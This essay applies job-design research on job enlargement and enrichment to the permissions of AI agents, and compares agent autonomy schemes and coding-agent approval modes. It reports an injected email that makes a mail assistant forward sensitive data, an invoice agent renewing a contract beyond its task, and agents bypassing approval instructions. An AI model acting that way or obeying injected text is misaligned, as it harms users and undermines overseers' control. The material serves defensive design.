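# Task breadth and decision authority in the permissions of AI agents

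## The origin of the distinction in job design

Suppose a company uses an AI system to answer billing questions. The system looks up the account, drafts a reply and proposes a refund if one seems due, and a member of staff reviews the draft before anything goes out. The company could expand the system's role in two ways. It could add another kind of task, such as answering delivery complaints, and keep the staff review. Or it could give the system more authority over its existing work by letting it send replies and pay refunds without review. Researchers in job design, the part of management studies concerned with how employers divide work into jobs, have drawn a similar distinction for employees since the 1960s. They call adding tasks job enlargement, or horizontal loading, and adding authority job enrichment, or vertical loading.

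The system in this example is an AI agent, which is an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using software tools, with some choice over which steps to take. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a database search or a payment service. Permissions are technically enforced rules on what the agent may do with its tools, to which resources and under what conditions. A permission that limits refunds to $50 makes the payment service reject anything larger, whereas if the company only tells the agent about the limit, the service can still pay out $500. Having someone read the drafts is an approval step, a point at which an action waits until a person or another system allows it.

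In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder held that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, a rule security engineers call least privilege. Under this rule, an agent handling delivery complaints should have access to shipping records but not to the payroll. The rule helps less in deciding whether a person should approve each refund, because refunds have to be paid either way and the size of the job alone does not determine whether approval is needed. Job design is a reasonable place to look for guidance, because employers have long had to decide which letters and payments a subordinate may send out unchecked.

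### Horizontal and vertical loading

The contrast goes back to the American psychologist Frederick Herzberg, whose article *One More Time: How Do You Motivate Employees?* appeared in 1968 and again in 2003, in Harvard Business Review's *Best of HBR*. Herzberg started from a theory of what makes people like or dislike their jobs. He pooled 12 investigations in which 1,685 employees, including nurses, food handlers and Finnish foremen, described events at work that had left them extremely satisfied or extremely dissatisfied. Of the factors that contributed to satisfaction, 81% were what he called motivators: achievement, recognition, responsibility, growth and the work itself. Of the factors that contributed to dissatisfaction, 69% were what he called hygiene factors, which concern the surroundings of the work, such as supervision, salary and company policy. Herzberg concluded that satisfaction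 and dissatisfaction have separate causes, so a pay rise can remove a grievance without making anyone want to do the job.

If that is right, an employer who wants motivated staff has to change the content of the job, and Herzberg thought most attempts to do so had gone wrong. He described four common ones under the name of horizontal loading:

- raising the output expected, so that someone who tightens 10,000 bolts a day tries for 20,000
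- adding another routine task, usually a clerical one
- rotating people among jobs that all need improvement (washing dishes for a while, then washing silverware)
- taking away the hardest parts of a job so that the worker gets through more of the easy parts

Herzberg objected that adding one meaningless task to another is adding zero to zero. He intended vertical loading to supply the motivators instead. He offered seven principles for it, including removing controls and granting more authority, but admitted that they were still rather general.

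Edward Lawler, an organizational psychologist, gave a plainer version of the distinction in 1969. According to *Work Redesign* (Campion, Mumford and colleagues, 2005), he defined horizontal enlargement as an increase in the number and variety of tasks at a similar level, and enrichment as the addition of tasks of planning and controlling the work. The paper describes enrichment as adding tasks and decisions that someone higher up, such as a supervisor, would typically perform. Lawler was also interested in motivation, but these definitions can be applied by asking whose decision it was before, regardless of how the employee feels about the change.

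### The stockholder correspondents

Herzberg's main illustration was an experiment with the stockholder correspondents of a very large corporation, who answered shareholders' letters of inquiry. The company had selected them carefully and trained them highly, and their work looked complex and challenging. Yet almost all measures of their performance and attitudes were low, and exit interviews confirmed that the work was not actually challenging.

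The experiment had four groups. One, the "achieving unit", had its job enriched, while a control group worked in the traditional way. The other two served to measure the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to work differently merely because they sense management's attention. Their results were substantially the same as the control group's, so Herzberg left them out of his summary. Pay and other hygiene factors followed their normal course in both the achieving unit and the control group.

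The project first rejected four suggestions that amounted to horizontal loading. One was to set firm daily quotas for letters that would be hard to reach. Another was to have the correspondents type their letters as well as compose them, or take on other clerical work. A third was to send all the difficult inquiries to a few people so that the rest could work fast, and have people swap places from time to time. The last was to rotate correspondents through units that served different customers. The achieving unit instead received seven vertical changes, at an average of about one a week over the first two months.

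| Before | After |
| --- | --- |
| The supervisor answered all specialized and difficult questions. | Each unit had its own subject experts, whom colleagues consulted before going to the supervisor. |
| The supervisor signed all letters. | Correspondents signed their own names. |
| The supervisor checked every correspondent's letters. | For the more experienced correspondents, verification fell from 100% to 10%, and supervisors did it at the correspondents' desks. |
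| Outgoing letters passed over the supervisor's desk. | Letters went directly to the mailroom. |
| Management constantly reminded the group how many letters needed answers. | Management spoke only of a full day's work, and in time stopped mentioning even that. |
| Correspondents relied on form letters. | Management encouraged more personal replies. |
| The supervisor and a verifier were responsible for quality and accuracy. | Each correspondent was personally responsible for both. |

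A shareholder service index measured performance by combining the quality of the letters, including their accuracy, with the speed of reply. Monthly measurements ran from February to the end of September, and the changes began after March. The achieving unit started out behind the control group and fell further after the changes began, which Herzberg attributed to uncertainty about the new responsibilities. Its performance improved in the third month, and by the end of the six months it was outperforming the control group. Each month's index averaged in the two months before it, so the improvement may have begun somewhat earlier than the index shows. The unit also had less absenteeism and, later, a much higher rate of promotion. On a 16-item questionnaire with a maximum score of 80, the achieving unit became much more positive about the job, while the control group stayed about the same.

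This evidence is encouraging but has some weaknesses. Herzberg was testing his own theory, and his article does not give the size of the groups. The achieving unit started from a low point, so some recovery was likely anyway, although that alone would not explain why it overtook the control group. The worst problem for the study of decision authority is probably that all seven changes were made together, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from letting people sign their letters and how much from checking fewer of them. The index included accuracy, so many more mistakes would presumably have shown up. But six months of letters from trained people provide little evidence about rare and serious errors, and a 10% check means something different at the volumes an AI agent can reach.

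### Tasks and decisions were never fully separate

Herzberg's vertical changes to a job concern tasks as well as decisions. Two of his seven vertical principles are plainly about authority: removing some controls while the employee stays accountable, and granting additional authority, or "job freedom". Another increases people's accountability for their own work, and another gives workers more information by sending periodic reports directly to them rather than to the supervisor. The other three change what the employee does: giving a person a complete natural unit of work, introducing new and more difficult tasks, and assigning specialized tasks in which the person can become an expert. A clerk who used to open insurance claims and now carries each one through to payment has a broader job by any ordinary standard, but Herzberg would count the change as vertical, even if a supervisor still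 signs off every step.

The horizontal examples are just as mixed. Doubling the number of bolts adds no new kind of task, and taking away the hard parts makes a job narrower. The four examples are alike in that Herzberg expected none of them to motivate anybody. He distinguished changes that supply motivators from changes that do not, and this distinction only roughly matches the one between deciding more and doing more.

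Herzberg's experiment separated task breadth from decision authority more clearly than his theory did. Of the seven changes in the achieving unit, only the appointment of subject experts clearly gave someone a new kind of work. Most of the others left the correspondents answering the same shareholders' letters but gave them responsibilities that had been the supervisor's, such as signing the letters or checking them before posting. The experiment resembles the decision about the reader of the billing replies more than his list of principles does.

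In ordinary jobs, task breadth and decision authority also tend to grow together. *Why Are Jobs Designed the Way They Are?* (2006) treats job design as a choice between planning exactly how to do the work in advance and asking workers to determine the process as they go. Its model predicts that multitasking, discretion, skill and interdependence among tasks complement one another. Data on actual jobs fit this prediction, and jobs with many tasks usually give workers more discretion. This may be partly because workers with some freedom broaden their own jobs. *The Importance of Job Autonomy, Cognitive Ability, and Job-Related Skill* reports a field study in which those three factors accounted for 23% of the variance in how broadly employees defined their roles, and broader roles went with better performance. When a broad and autonomous job goes well, an employer therefore has trouble telling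 whether the breadth or the autonomy is responsible.

Managers and employees may disagree about which kind of change has occurred. Campion and colleagues cite 1990 research on downsizing by Tombaugh and White, in which managers saw added responsibility and decision-making as enrichment, but employees saw the same changes as enlargement and overload.

### Later studies of enlarged and enriched jobs

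Later researchers measured the effects of the two kinds of change, but they seldom isolated authority. *Interdisciplinary Examination of the Costs and Benefits of Enlarged Jobs* (Campion and McClelland, 1991) studied enlargement alone, at a large financial services company that had divided its paperwork among specialized clerks. Coders used rules to assign codes to files, and keyers entered the information into a computer. Management combined the two into a "processor" job, and the researchers compared processors with separate coders and keyers across five sites. They surveyed 377 employees and 80 managers from 11 clerical jobs, and eight analysts supplied another 90 ratings. They took no measurements before the change, and the company had not assigned people to the new job at random.

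The processor job was rated less boring and better for customer service. Managers also rated it more satisfying and better for catching errors, but employees' ratings showed only a marginal gain in satisfaction and no difference in catching errors. As for drawbacks, employees reported that the job needed more training, and managers rated it higher on the factors that companies use to set pay. The extra mistakes and mental overload the researchers had predicted did not appear. Differences averaged around half a standard deviation, which is fairly large for research of this kind. However, when Campion and McClelland controlled for pay, the difference in satisfaction disappeared and several others became marginal or nonsignificant. They argue that this correction may be too strict, because a bigger job is more likely to cause higher pay than the reverse. That seems fair, but the case for enlargement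 is still weaker than it first looks.

The effects also depended on which task a clerk took on. Some employees in the study had absorbed the duties of a supporting job. Phoning other offices for missing information brought mostly benefits, while quality checking brought mostly drawbacks, including higher requirements for training and basic skills. Campion and McClelland classed both as enlargement because they considered the added tasks to be of a similar skill level, and they warned that results for enrichment could differ. By Lawler's definition, though, checking is part of controlling the work, so quality checking is arguably a vertical addition. The boundary between enlargement and enrichment is therefore a matter of judgment, even in a study designed around one kind of change.

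Campion and McClelland published a follow-up in 1993, with less favorable results for the combined job. *Building better jobs for feds* (Kelman, 2012) describes what appears to be this study, without naming the researchers, as a two-year experiment with clerks at a financial services company. The company combined coding and keying for some clerks. Others continued only to code, but for more product areas, each with its own information and cost structure. The clerks with combined tasks made more errors, worked less efficiently, and reported lower satisfaction and more mental overload than before. Among the clerks with more products to understand, errors and overload fell and satisfaction rose. Campion and colleagues, who put the number of employees at over 400, similarly summarize the added tasks as having mainly drawbacks and the added knowledge as having mainly benefits.

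Campion and colleagues call the added product areas "knowledge enrichment", but in Kelman's description the clerks coded more kinds of file and took over no decisions from their supervisor. The study therefore compares two ways of broadening a job, which it finds can have opposite effects, rather than comparing enlargement with enrichment. Kelman also cautions that the jobs were relatively low-skilled and the findings may not carry over to other kinds of work.

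Two further studies come closer to separating breadth from authority. Their outcome is role breadth self-efficacy, employees' confidence that they can carry out a broader and more proactive set of tasks than their jobs formally require. In *Enhancing role breadth self-efficacy*, Parker (1998) first surveyed 580 employees and found that enrichment, enlargement and membership of improvement groups were the main organizational predictors of this confidence. A second survey covered 622 employees. Among the 459 whose change over time Parker could examine, increased enrichment and better communication predicted growing confidence. This is stronger evidence than a single survey gives, since confident people may end up in the richer jobs.

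Axtell and Parker (2003), in *Promoting Role Breadth Self-Efficacy Through Involvement, Work Redesign and Training*, also followed employees over time. Confidence rose with increased control over tasks, broader training and membership of an active improvement group. However, employees whose jobs had been enlarged were less confident later on, after Axtell and Parker controlled for greater involvement. They therefore warn against giving people more tasks without more autonomy and influence, and note that organizations often believe they are empowering their staff when they are only enlarging the workload. Both studies measured how capable people felt, so neither shows that the confident employees made better decisions.

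Researchers know less about whether job enrichment raises output than about whether it improves attitudes, partly because they studied attitudes more closely. Campion and McClelland counted more than 20 earlier field studies of job redesign. Most interventions meant to motivate people had the desired effects, but the evaluations focused on motivational features of the job and on outcomes such as satisfaction. Campion and colleagues reviewed the field in 2005 and listed satisfaction, motivation, retention and customer service as the typical benefits of designing jobs to motivate, and training, errors and stress as the typical drawbacks. Many of the usual recommendations increased satisfaction but reduced efficiency.

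Individual field experiments have had different results. In *Effects of job redesign*, Lawler, Hackman and Kaufman (1973) examined a change that gave operators more variety and autonomy. Work motivation and job involvement stayed the same, but older employees became less satisfied with their relationships at work, and supervisors whose jobs the change affected felt less secure. Herzberg had warned of trouble with supervisors, who might have little to do once they no longer checked their workers' work, though he expected them to find more useful tasks. At one chemical company he knew of, supervisors of laboratory assistants came to spend their time on performance reviews and thorough training, which they had previously done only as a routine.

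Grant, Fried and Juillerat (2012) describe a more favorable case, a study of bank tellers by the management researcher Ricky Griffin. After a period of adaptation, supervisors rated the performance of tellers with enriched jobs as significantly better in both quality and quantity. The improvement lasted at least four years, far longer than Herzberg's six months. However, the supervisors' expectations may have influenced their ratings. *Managements Ecstasy and Disparity Over Job Enrichment* reports on four plants that redesigned their jobs. Managers at two of them had heard in advance that productivity would rise, while managers at the other two had not. The gains in output followed the managers' expectations. Some of the success of enrichment programs may therefore be due to the enthusiasm of the people who ran them.

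Herzberg intended enrichment to motivate people. His theory rests on a human need for psychological growth, and most of the outcomes in the later research, such as boredom, satisfaction and confidence, concern the person doing the job. An employer may reasonably stop checking most of an experienced correspondent's letters in part because people take more care over letters they sign themselves. Nobody has similar grounds to expect an AI agent's replies to improve because staff have stopped reading them. A company that lets its agent pay refunds without review has to justify the change by how many refunds are correct, how much sooner customers get their money, and how much the agent could pay out by mistake before someone stops it.

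## Defining task breadth and decision authority for AI agents

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the case against the shop's refund policy, decides whether and how much to refund, and writes a reply. If the amount is $50 or less, the payment service pays it and the reply goes out. If it is more, the payment service holds the money and the reply waits until a member of staff approves the refund. The agent can read orders and customers' accounts and add notes to a case, but it cannot change prices or see the payroll.

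The shop has settled three separate things about this agent's role:

- Task breadth is the kinds of task people may assign to the agent. The refund agent has one, refund requests for kitchen goods.
- Decision authority is the choices the agent may make and put into effect without another party's agreement. The refund agent may pay up to $50 and may decide what to write to those customers.
- Resource access is the data, systems and money the agent can read, change or spend. Here it covers the orders, the accounts, the case notes and the refund function of the payment service.

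Horizontal expansion gives an agent new kinds of task without changing its decision authority, while vertical expansion gives it more authority over the tasks it already has. Either kind may also expand the agent's access to resources. For example, an agent that starts handling delivery complaints will need the shipping records, but one that can now issue refunds without review may need no new access.

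### Choices that take effect

When the refund agent proposes a $300 refund and a staff member approves it, the staff member makes the decision, even though the agent has done most of the work. But if the agent refuses a $300 request, the refusal goes out without review because a refund of $0 is below the $50 limit. The limit caps how much the agent can overpay on one request but doesn't restrict its authority to refuse refunds. A shop worried about unfair refusals would need a separate approval step for them.

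Authority is also set for each task rather than for the agent as a whole. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Dayos, an automation company, divided up the work for an agent it uses for internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent completes password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it finds the probable cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve the fix before it runs. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Security changes are therefore outside its task breadth, and it has more authority over password resets than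 over failed connections. The agent also decides how urgent and complex each incoming request is, and a request it misjudges could presumably be handled incorrectly.

Resource access needs its own definition because approval steps do not cover everything an agent does with it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts replies. If a person has to approve each reply, the agent has little authority over what customers receive. But the agent has already read their records, and approving the reply neither undoes that nor stops the information from leaving by another permitted route.

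In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it to keep invoices moving. The vendor may be approved and the price may be within the agent's payment limit, but the renewal falls outside the agent's task because it commits the company to a contract. Checks on access and amount would both allow the payment, so only a limit on task breadth, meaning a rule about what the agent is there to do, would stop it.

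### Capability and consequence

Capability is what the underlying model is able to do, and it settles none of these three questions. A model may be able to judge a $2,000 claim while the shop still sends every such claim to its staff. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) builds its argument on the claim that developers can choose how much an agent does on its own even when its abilities and surroundings stay the same. A strong agent may have to consult its user before each action, and a fairly weak one may run alone on simple, well-defined work.

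The proposed test fits this idea less well. An evaluator first has the agent attempt a set of tasks without help, then increases user involvement until the agent's success rate passes a threshold. The minimum involvement needed to pass determines the agent's level. This comes close to measuring capability, since an agent that tends to ask for advice it doesn't need could still pass the first round alone.

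Consequence is how large an action's effect is and how easily someone can reverse it. When assessing risk, IMDA separates it from autonomy, treating reversibility as one factor in how bad a failure would be and autonomy as one factor in how likely a failure is. Two agents that both act without asking can do very different amounts of harm. An agent that schedules meetings can reschedule them, but one that e-mails people outside the organization cannot take the message back.

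This division is useful but slightly too simple. Autonomy affects the size of the harm as well as its probability, because a mistake that nobody reviews can continue for longer and lead to others. OpenAI combines the two in a measure it calls the maximum completed effect, which is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. For the refund agent, this is the total it could pay out in small refunds before somebody noticed, rather than $50, because the shop requires no independent decision between one small refund and the next.

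### How existing schemes draw the line

Several organizations have proposed similar distinctions, though they use the same terms differently. IMDA separates action-space from autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. Autonomy is the degree to which it can decide how to act towards a goal, which depends on its instructions and how much people are involved. IMDA distinguishes four degrees of involvement, ranging from a person approving every action to people only observing, perhaps with an audit afterwards.

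A chart in the framework shows how action-space and autonomy can be combined for a software engineering agent. An agent with a small action-space and more autonomy may search and read any file to diagnose a problem but cannot change anything. An agent with a large action-space and less autonomy may browse the web and modify files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure.

Autonomy in this sense is close to decision authority. Action-space is close to resource access and is a poor guide to task breadth. IMDA notes that agents that operate a computer and a browser can do anything a person could do with them. If the shop rebuilt its refund agent this way, the action-space would grow enormously, but the agent would still have one kind of task.

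The Singapore framework uses the word "authority" in two senses. IMDA gives it as another name for action-space, so an agent with a great deal of authority in that sense may still need approval for everything it does. The framework's advice on authorization also uses the word for permissions, which should be narrow and no greater than those of the person the agent works for. However, a case study in the framework from the bank OCBC lists "No decision authority" among the limits on its agents' autonomy. OCBC's agents draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth, and people validate the memos and make the decisions, so the phrase refers to decision authority as defined above. OCBC also lists each agent's narrow task as a limit on autonomy, which treats task breadth as part of autonomy rather than action-space.

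Feng and colleagues draw the line in nearly the same place and call the two sides agency and autonomy. By agency they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which an agent's tools can restrict. By autonomy they mean the extent to which developers design the agent to operate without its user's involvement. An agent that can only call a calculator has low agency, but if it runs all day in the background with nobody supervising, it has high autonomy. They then define five levels of autonomy by the role the user plays:

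1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user supplies preferences and direction while the agent takes the lead.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it cannot proceed alone, for instance because it lacks a password or needs sign-off for a consequential action.
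5. As an observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The levels make it easy to picture working with an agent, but they are less suited to writing permissions. Each level describes the user's part in a whole piece of work, while the refund agent's level changes with the amount, since a $300 refund needs a staff member's approval and a $30 refund involves nobody. The levels also describe how developers design an agent to behave, which is weaker than a rule the agent cannot break. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, IMDA prefers that systems enforce human approval wherever possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask.

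*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, by the software security nonprofit OWASP, describes a weakness that lets an AI system do damage when the model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. The weakness has three root causes. Excessive functionality means the agent's tools can do things the application does not need. Excessive permissions means those tools have more rights on other systems than they need. Excessive autonomy means high-impact actions go ahead without independent verification and approval.

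OWASP illustrates all three with an assistant that summarizes a person's incoming mail. The developer chose a mail tool that can also send messages. An attacker sends an e-mail with hidden instructions that cause the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. A tool that could only read mail would have prevented this by removing the excess functionality. Logging in to the mail service with read-only rights would have removed the excess permission. Requiring the user to review every draft and press "send" would have removed the excess autonomy. OWASP also mentions limiting how fast the assistant can send mail, but as a way to reduce damage rather than prevent the problem.

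Functionality and permissions both concern resource access, but separating them is good engineering advice because developers fix them in different places. Autonomy is again close to decision authority. The scheme barely covers kinds of task, since OWASP judges excess against the application's intended operation and takes that operation as given. If the owner decided that the assistant should also answer mail, the ability to send mail would no longer be excessive.

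Practitioners now take the problem more seriously. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP has also published a separate list for agents. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario present it as an attempt to go deeper than the earlier entry on excessive agency. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that the new list introduces "least agency", the principle that an agent should get only the minimum autonomy it requires for safe, bounded tasks. The name echoes least privilege, but the principle as reported limits an agent's freedom to act rather than its access. "Agency" in "least agency" therefore means roughly what Feng and colleagues call autonomy, while in "excessive agency"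 it also covers access.

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), makes a similar distinction. It defines agency as the actions an agent is permitted and able to take, and autonomy as the agent's freedom to decide and act without human intervention. AWS notes that an agent can have much of one and little of the other, but largely drops the distinction in its four categories of agent, where both increase together from none to limited, high and full.

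AWS illustrates its categories with an agent that arranges meetings. In the second category, the agent finds a time and asks the user before sending the invitation. In the third, it books the slot itself. The only clear change is that the agent no longer asks for approval, yet AWS rates both agency and autonomy as rising from limited to high. AWS has no category for an agent with many tools and little freedom.

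| Scheme | Term closest to resource access | Term closest to decision authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMDA | action-space, also "authority" or "capabilities" | autonomy, also "decision-making" |
| Feng and colleagues | agency | autonomy |
| OWASP | functionality and permissions | autonomy |
| AWS | agency | autonomy |

The schemes largely agree on what decision authority is, even when they use different terms for it, but none treats task breadth as a separate dimension. That is understandable in security guidance, which is mainly concerned with what an attacker or a faulty model could reach. But a company deciding what work to give an agent needs to consider task breadth as well as decision authority.

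### Classifying changes to the refund agent

Raising the refund limit from $50 to $500 is a vertical change. The agent does the same task with the same tools, but takes over decisions that staff used to make. IMDA's scheme could put this change on either axis, because the transactions an agent can execute are part of action-space, while approval for payments above a set amount is part of autonomy. The higher limit enlarges the action-space if the payment service used to reject payments over $50, and increases autonomy if it used to hold them for approval. In both cases, the agent can now pay out $400 on its own judgment, and the largest possible single overpayment has grown tenfold.

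Now suppose the shop starts to sell clothes and sends those refund requests to the same agent. If the $50 limit stays and staff still approve larger refunds, this is a horizontal change, provided that clothing refunds count as a new kind of task. There is no natural unit for counting kinds of task, but one workable test is whether the agent needs different rules, information or tools to do the work properly. A new color of saucepan would not meet this test, but clothes probably do, because the agent has to consider sizes and whether the customer has worn the item.

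Letting a refund agent handle clothes as well as pans may still give it new choices to make, even if the limit stays at $50. The agent can usually tell from a photograph whether a pan arrived dented, but a rule that refunds clothes that "do not fit as expected" leaves far more to its judgment. Feng and colleagues account for a similar problem in their proposed certificate, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. Giving the agent a new tool that can alter a database could invalidate the certificate, because it adds situations in which the agent might need to ask.

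The right to approve another agent's refunds is harder to classify. Suppose a second agent handles refunds by telephone, and the shop lets the first agent approve any of those above $50. This adds breadth because reviewing is a new kind of task, and it adds authority because the first agent, rather than staff, now decides whether to release the money. If the first agent only flagged suspicious refunds and staff still decided on each one, the change would be horizontal because it would add only breadth.

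The telephone agent's formal permissions have not changed, since its larger refunds still wait for approval. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another AI, so their approver level covers both agents that answer to a person and agents that answer to another agent. The difference matters a great deal to the shop, because a $2,000 refund can now go out without any person seeing it.

A vaguer goal can give an agent more authority without any change to its permissions. If the shop replaces "apply the refund policy" with "keep customers happy at a reasonable cost", the agent chooses what counts as a good outcome, which the people who wrote the policy had previously decided. IMDA similarly notes that an agent that has to follow a detailed procedure has fewer decisions to make than one that uses its own judgment. Larger payments still need approval, so the new authority covers only small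 refunds, refusals and the wording of replies. But a vague goal also makes the limits of the task less clear. If the refund agent can issue gift vouchers, it might infer that one would help, much as the invoice agent might infer that renewing a subscription would help. The change is mainly vertical, but it also adds some breadth that the shop may not have intended.

The most awkward case is a much longer task. Suppose a restaurant chain has returned 200 items over several months and wants a refund. The agent has to match the items to deliveries, work out which ones were damaged and by whom, and propose a total. It has the same tools and limit as for any other refund request, and a member of staff approves the total before the shop pays. No one has given the agent any extra authority, yet the total depends on hundreds of smaller choices, and the person approving it will probably see only a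 few of them.

The tasks that models can complete are getting longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original chart, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially in the updated one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Doubling every four months means growing eightfold in a year. If a model makes choices at a steady rate and its work is reviewed only at the end, each approval of a task eight times as long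 covers eight times as many choices.

The horizon measures capability, and a company should be careful when using it to decide how long an agent may work between reviews. It is based on how long tasks take humans, so an agent may finish a day's work in much less than a day. A 50% success rate is also far below what a shop needs for payments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring the horizon at 99% success would require many more tasks, which would have to be very short. It adds that METR's tasks are "cleaner" than real work, and that agents did worse on messier ones.

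The exact time horizons are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, though the pace of improvement hardly changes under different analyses.

The kind of choice also matters. Models are still weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding, as Newsroom America also reports. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. In the restaurant's claim, matching 200 items to delivery notes has checkable answers, but deciding who was responsible for a cracked dish often does not. A person who looks only at the total cannot tell which parts depended on judgment.

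By the definitions above, the longer task is neither a horizontal nor a vertical expansion, because a person still approves the only action that takes effect. That seems too lenient to the shop. It would be safer to treat any increase in the work done between approvals as a grant of authority and to add a checkpoint, for example after the agent decides which items count as damaged.

### The argument for granting them separately

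If a company can tell the two kinds of expansion apart, it can be generous with one and strict with the other. An agent that takes on delivery complaints, while staff still approve anything costly, can do limited harm, and the staff learn how well it does the work. Letting it act alone is riskier. The company should therefore widen the agent's tasks fairly early, hold its authority down, and extend that authority one task at a time as the agent proves reliable. This argument depends on five premises:

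1. A company can set task breadth and decision authority separately.
2. Adding tasks leaves authority unchanged.
3. An approval step keeps the decision with a person.
4. Errors surface in time for someone to correct them.
5. A good record justifies more authority.

Most of this was plausible for Herzberg's stockholder correspondents. A supervisor who read every letter before it went out could really decide whether to send it. The correspondents worked at a human pace, so a complaint about one bad letter could arrive before the same person had written thousands more.

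The best-supported premise so far is that an AI agent's task breadth and decision authority can be set separately. Feng and colleagues and AWS both accept this in principle, although that does not show that products on the market are built this way. The clothing refunds example casts some doubt on the idea that adding tasks leaves authority unchanged. On approval, IMDA warns that people who have to oversee agents continuously may come to trust them too readily or stop paying attention to alerts, and that agents can act too fast for anyone to catch an unauthorized action before it does harm.

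Dayos accepts that it may discover mistakes late when its agent handles password resets and similar requests. A reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly, which the company considers enough because every such action is reversible. A shop needs to catch mistaken payments to customers sooner, because the customers may not return the money.

The premise about a good record depends on the premises before it. If reviewers approve refunds without reading them carefully, or if nobody notices wrong refusals, the agent's record will look good whether or not its decisions were good.

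## Measuring breadth and authority separately in coding agents

A company can set an agent's task breadth and decision authority separately only if the available products allow it. Coding agents, which write and change software, are a good place to check because they come with built-in modes meant to give them more or less freedom. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured what OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Anomaly's OpenCode permit in practice, across 13 configurations in total.

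For each configuration, Chen and colleagues measured how much the whole system can do, which they call system authority, and how many participants it takes to do it. A participant is a person or an AI model with its own permissions, such as the assistant that runs commands or the user who approves them. The term "system authority" is a little confusing because it includes everything the assistant can do only with someone else's consent, so "reach" is a plainer word. Reach is close to resource access, while the number of participants measures decision authority, because the fewer participants an outcome needs, the more of the decision the assistant makes alone.

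### From a list of outcomes to two numbers

The method starts from a fixed list of 599 outcomes that someone might want to control, such as reading a file of passwords, deploying software, deleting a database or cancelling a customer's order. Each entry describes a result rather than a tool, so deleting a file is the same outcome whichever program does it. An outcome counts only if it is fully achieved. For example, a deployment must change the running application, and replacing a login credential must include retiring the old one.

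The next step is to find, for each outcome, the minimal groups of participants who can bring it about. A group is minimal if its members can achieve the outcome together but could not if any one of them were missing. For example, if a clerk can make a payment alone, the clerk and a colleague are not a minimal group for that payment, because the colleague isn't needed.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with three banks, each of which may owe a client compensation:

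- At bank A, the case handler has no access to payments, so no group can compensate the client.
- At bank B, the case handler can pay directly. The only minimal group is the case handler.
- At bank C, the case handler can only request a payment and a payment reviewer can only approve one. The only minimal group is the two of them together.

Going from A to B extends what the bank can do, while going from B to C leaves that unchanged but prevents anyone from doing it alone.

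Two formulas turn the groups into scores for a whole configuration. Let *m*(*x*) be the number of participants in the smallest group that can bring about outcome *x*. Then:

*v* = (number of reachable outcomes) / (number of outcomes on the list)

*m̄* = (sum of *m*(*x*) over the reachable outcomes) / (number of reachable outcomes)

If compensation is the only outcome on the list, bank A has *v* = 0 and no value for *m̄*, since there is nothing to average. Bank B has *v* = 1 and *m̄* = 1, and bank C has *v* = 1 and *m̄* = 2.

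The value of *m*(*x*) is the size of the smallest group required across all situations the configuration allows. If bank C let a weekend case handler pay without review, compensation would need one participant, no matter how many weekday payments were reviewed. This rule is sensible for permissions because they determine what could happen rather than what usually does.

To apply the method, Chen and colleagues inspected the source code of one fixed version of each product and ran experiments in simulated environments with made-up data and credentials. They supplied the approvals themselves, so no real user judged any request. If they missed a way to achieve an outcome, the true reach is larger than they report, or the true number of participants is smaller, so their figures tend to make the products look more restricted than they are.

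### What the modes change

| Configuration | Reachable outcomes (of 599) | Need one participant | Need two | Average (*m̄*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex Ask | 597 | 318 | 279 | 1.467 |
| Codex Auto | 597 | 318 | 279 | 1.467 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build | 537 | 537 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 1.857 |
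| Gemini CLI Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 1.692 |
| Gemini CLI Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 1.013 |
| Gemini CLI Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 1.092 |

Codex has separate settings for the two kinds of limit. According to OpenAI, the sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do, such as where it can write and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. The user gives the approvals in Ask mode. In Auto mode, a second AI model gives them, an option OpenAI introduced in April 2026. OpenAI says Full Access removes both the sandbox limits and the approval prompts.

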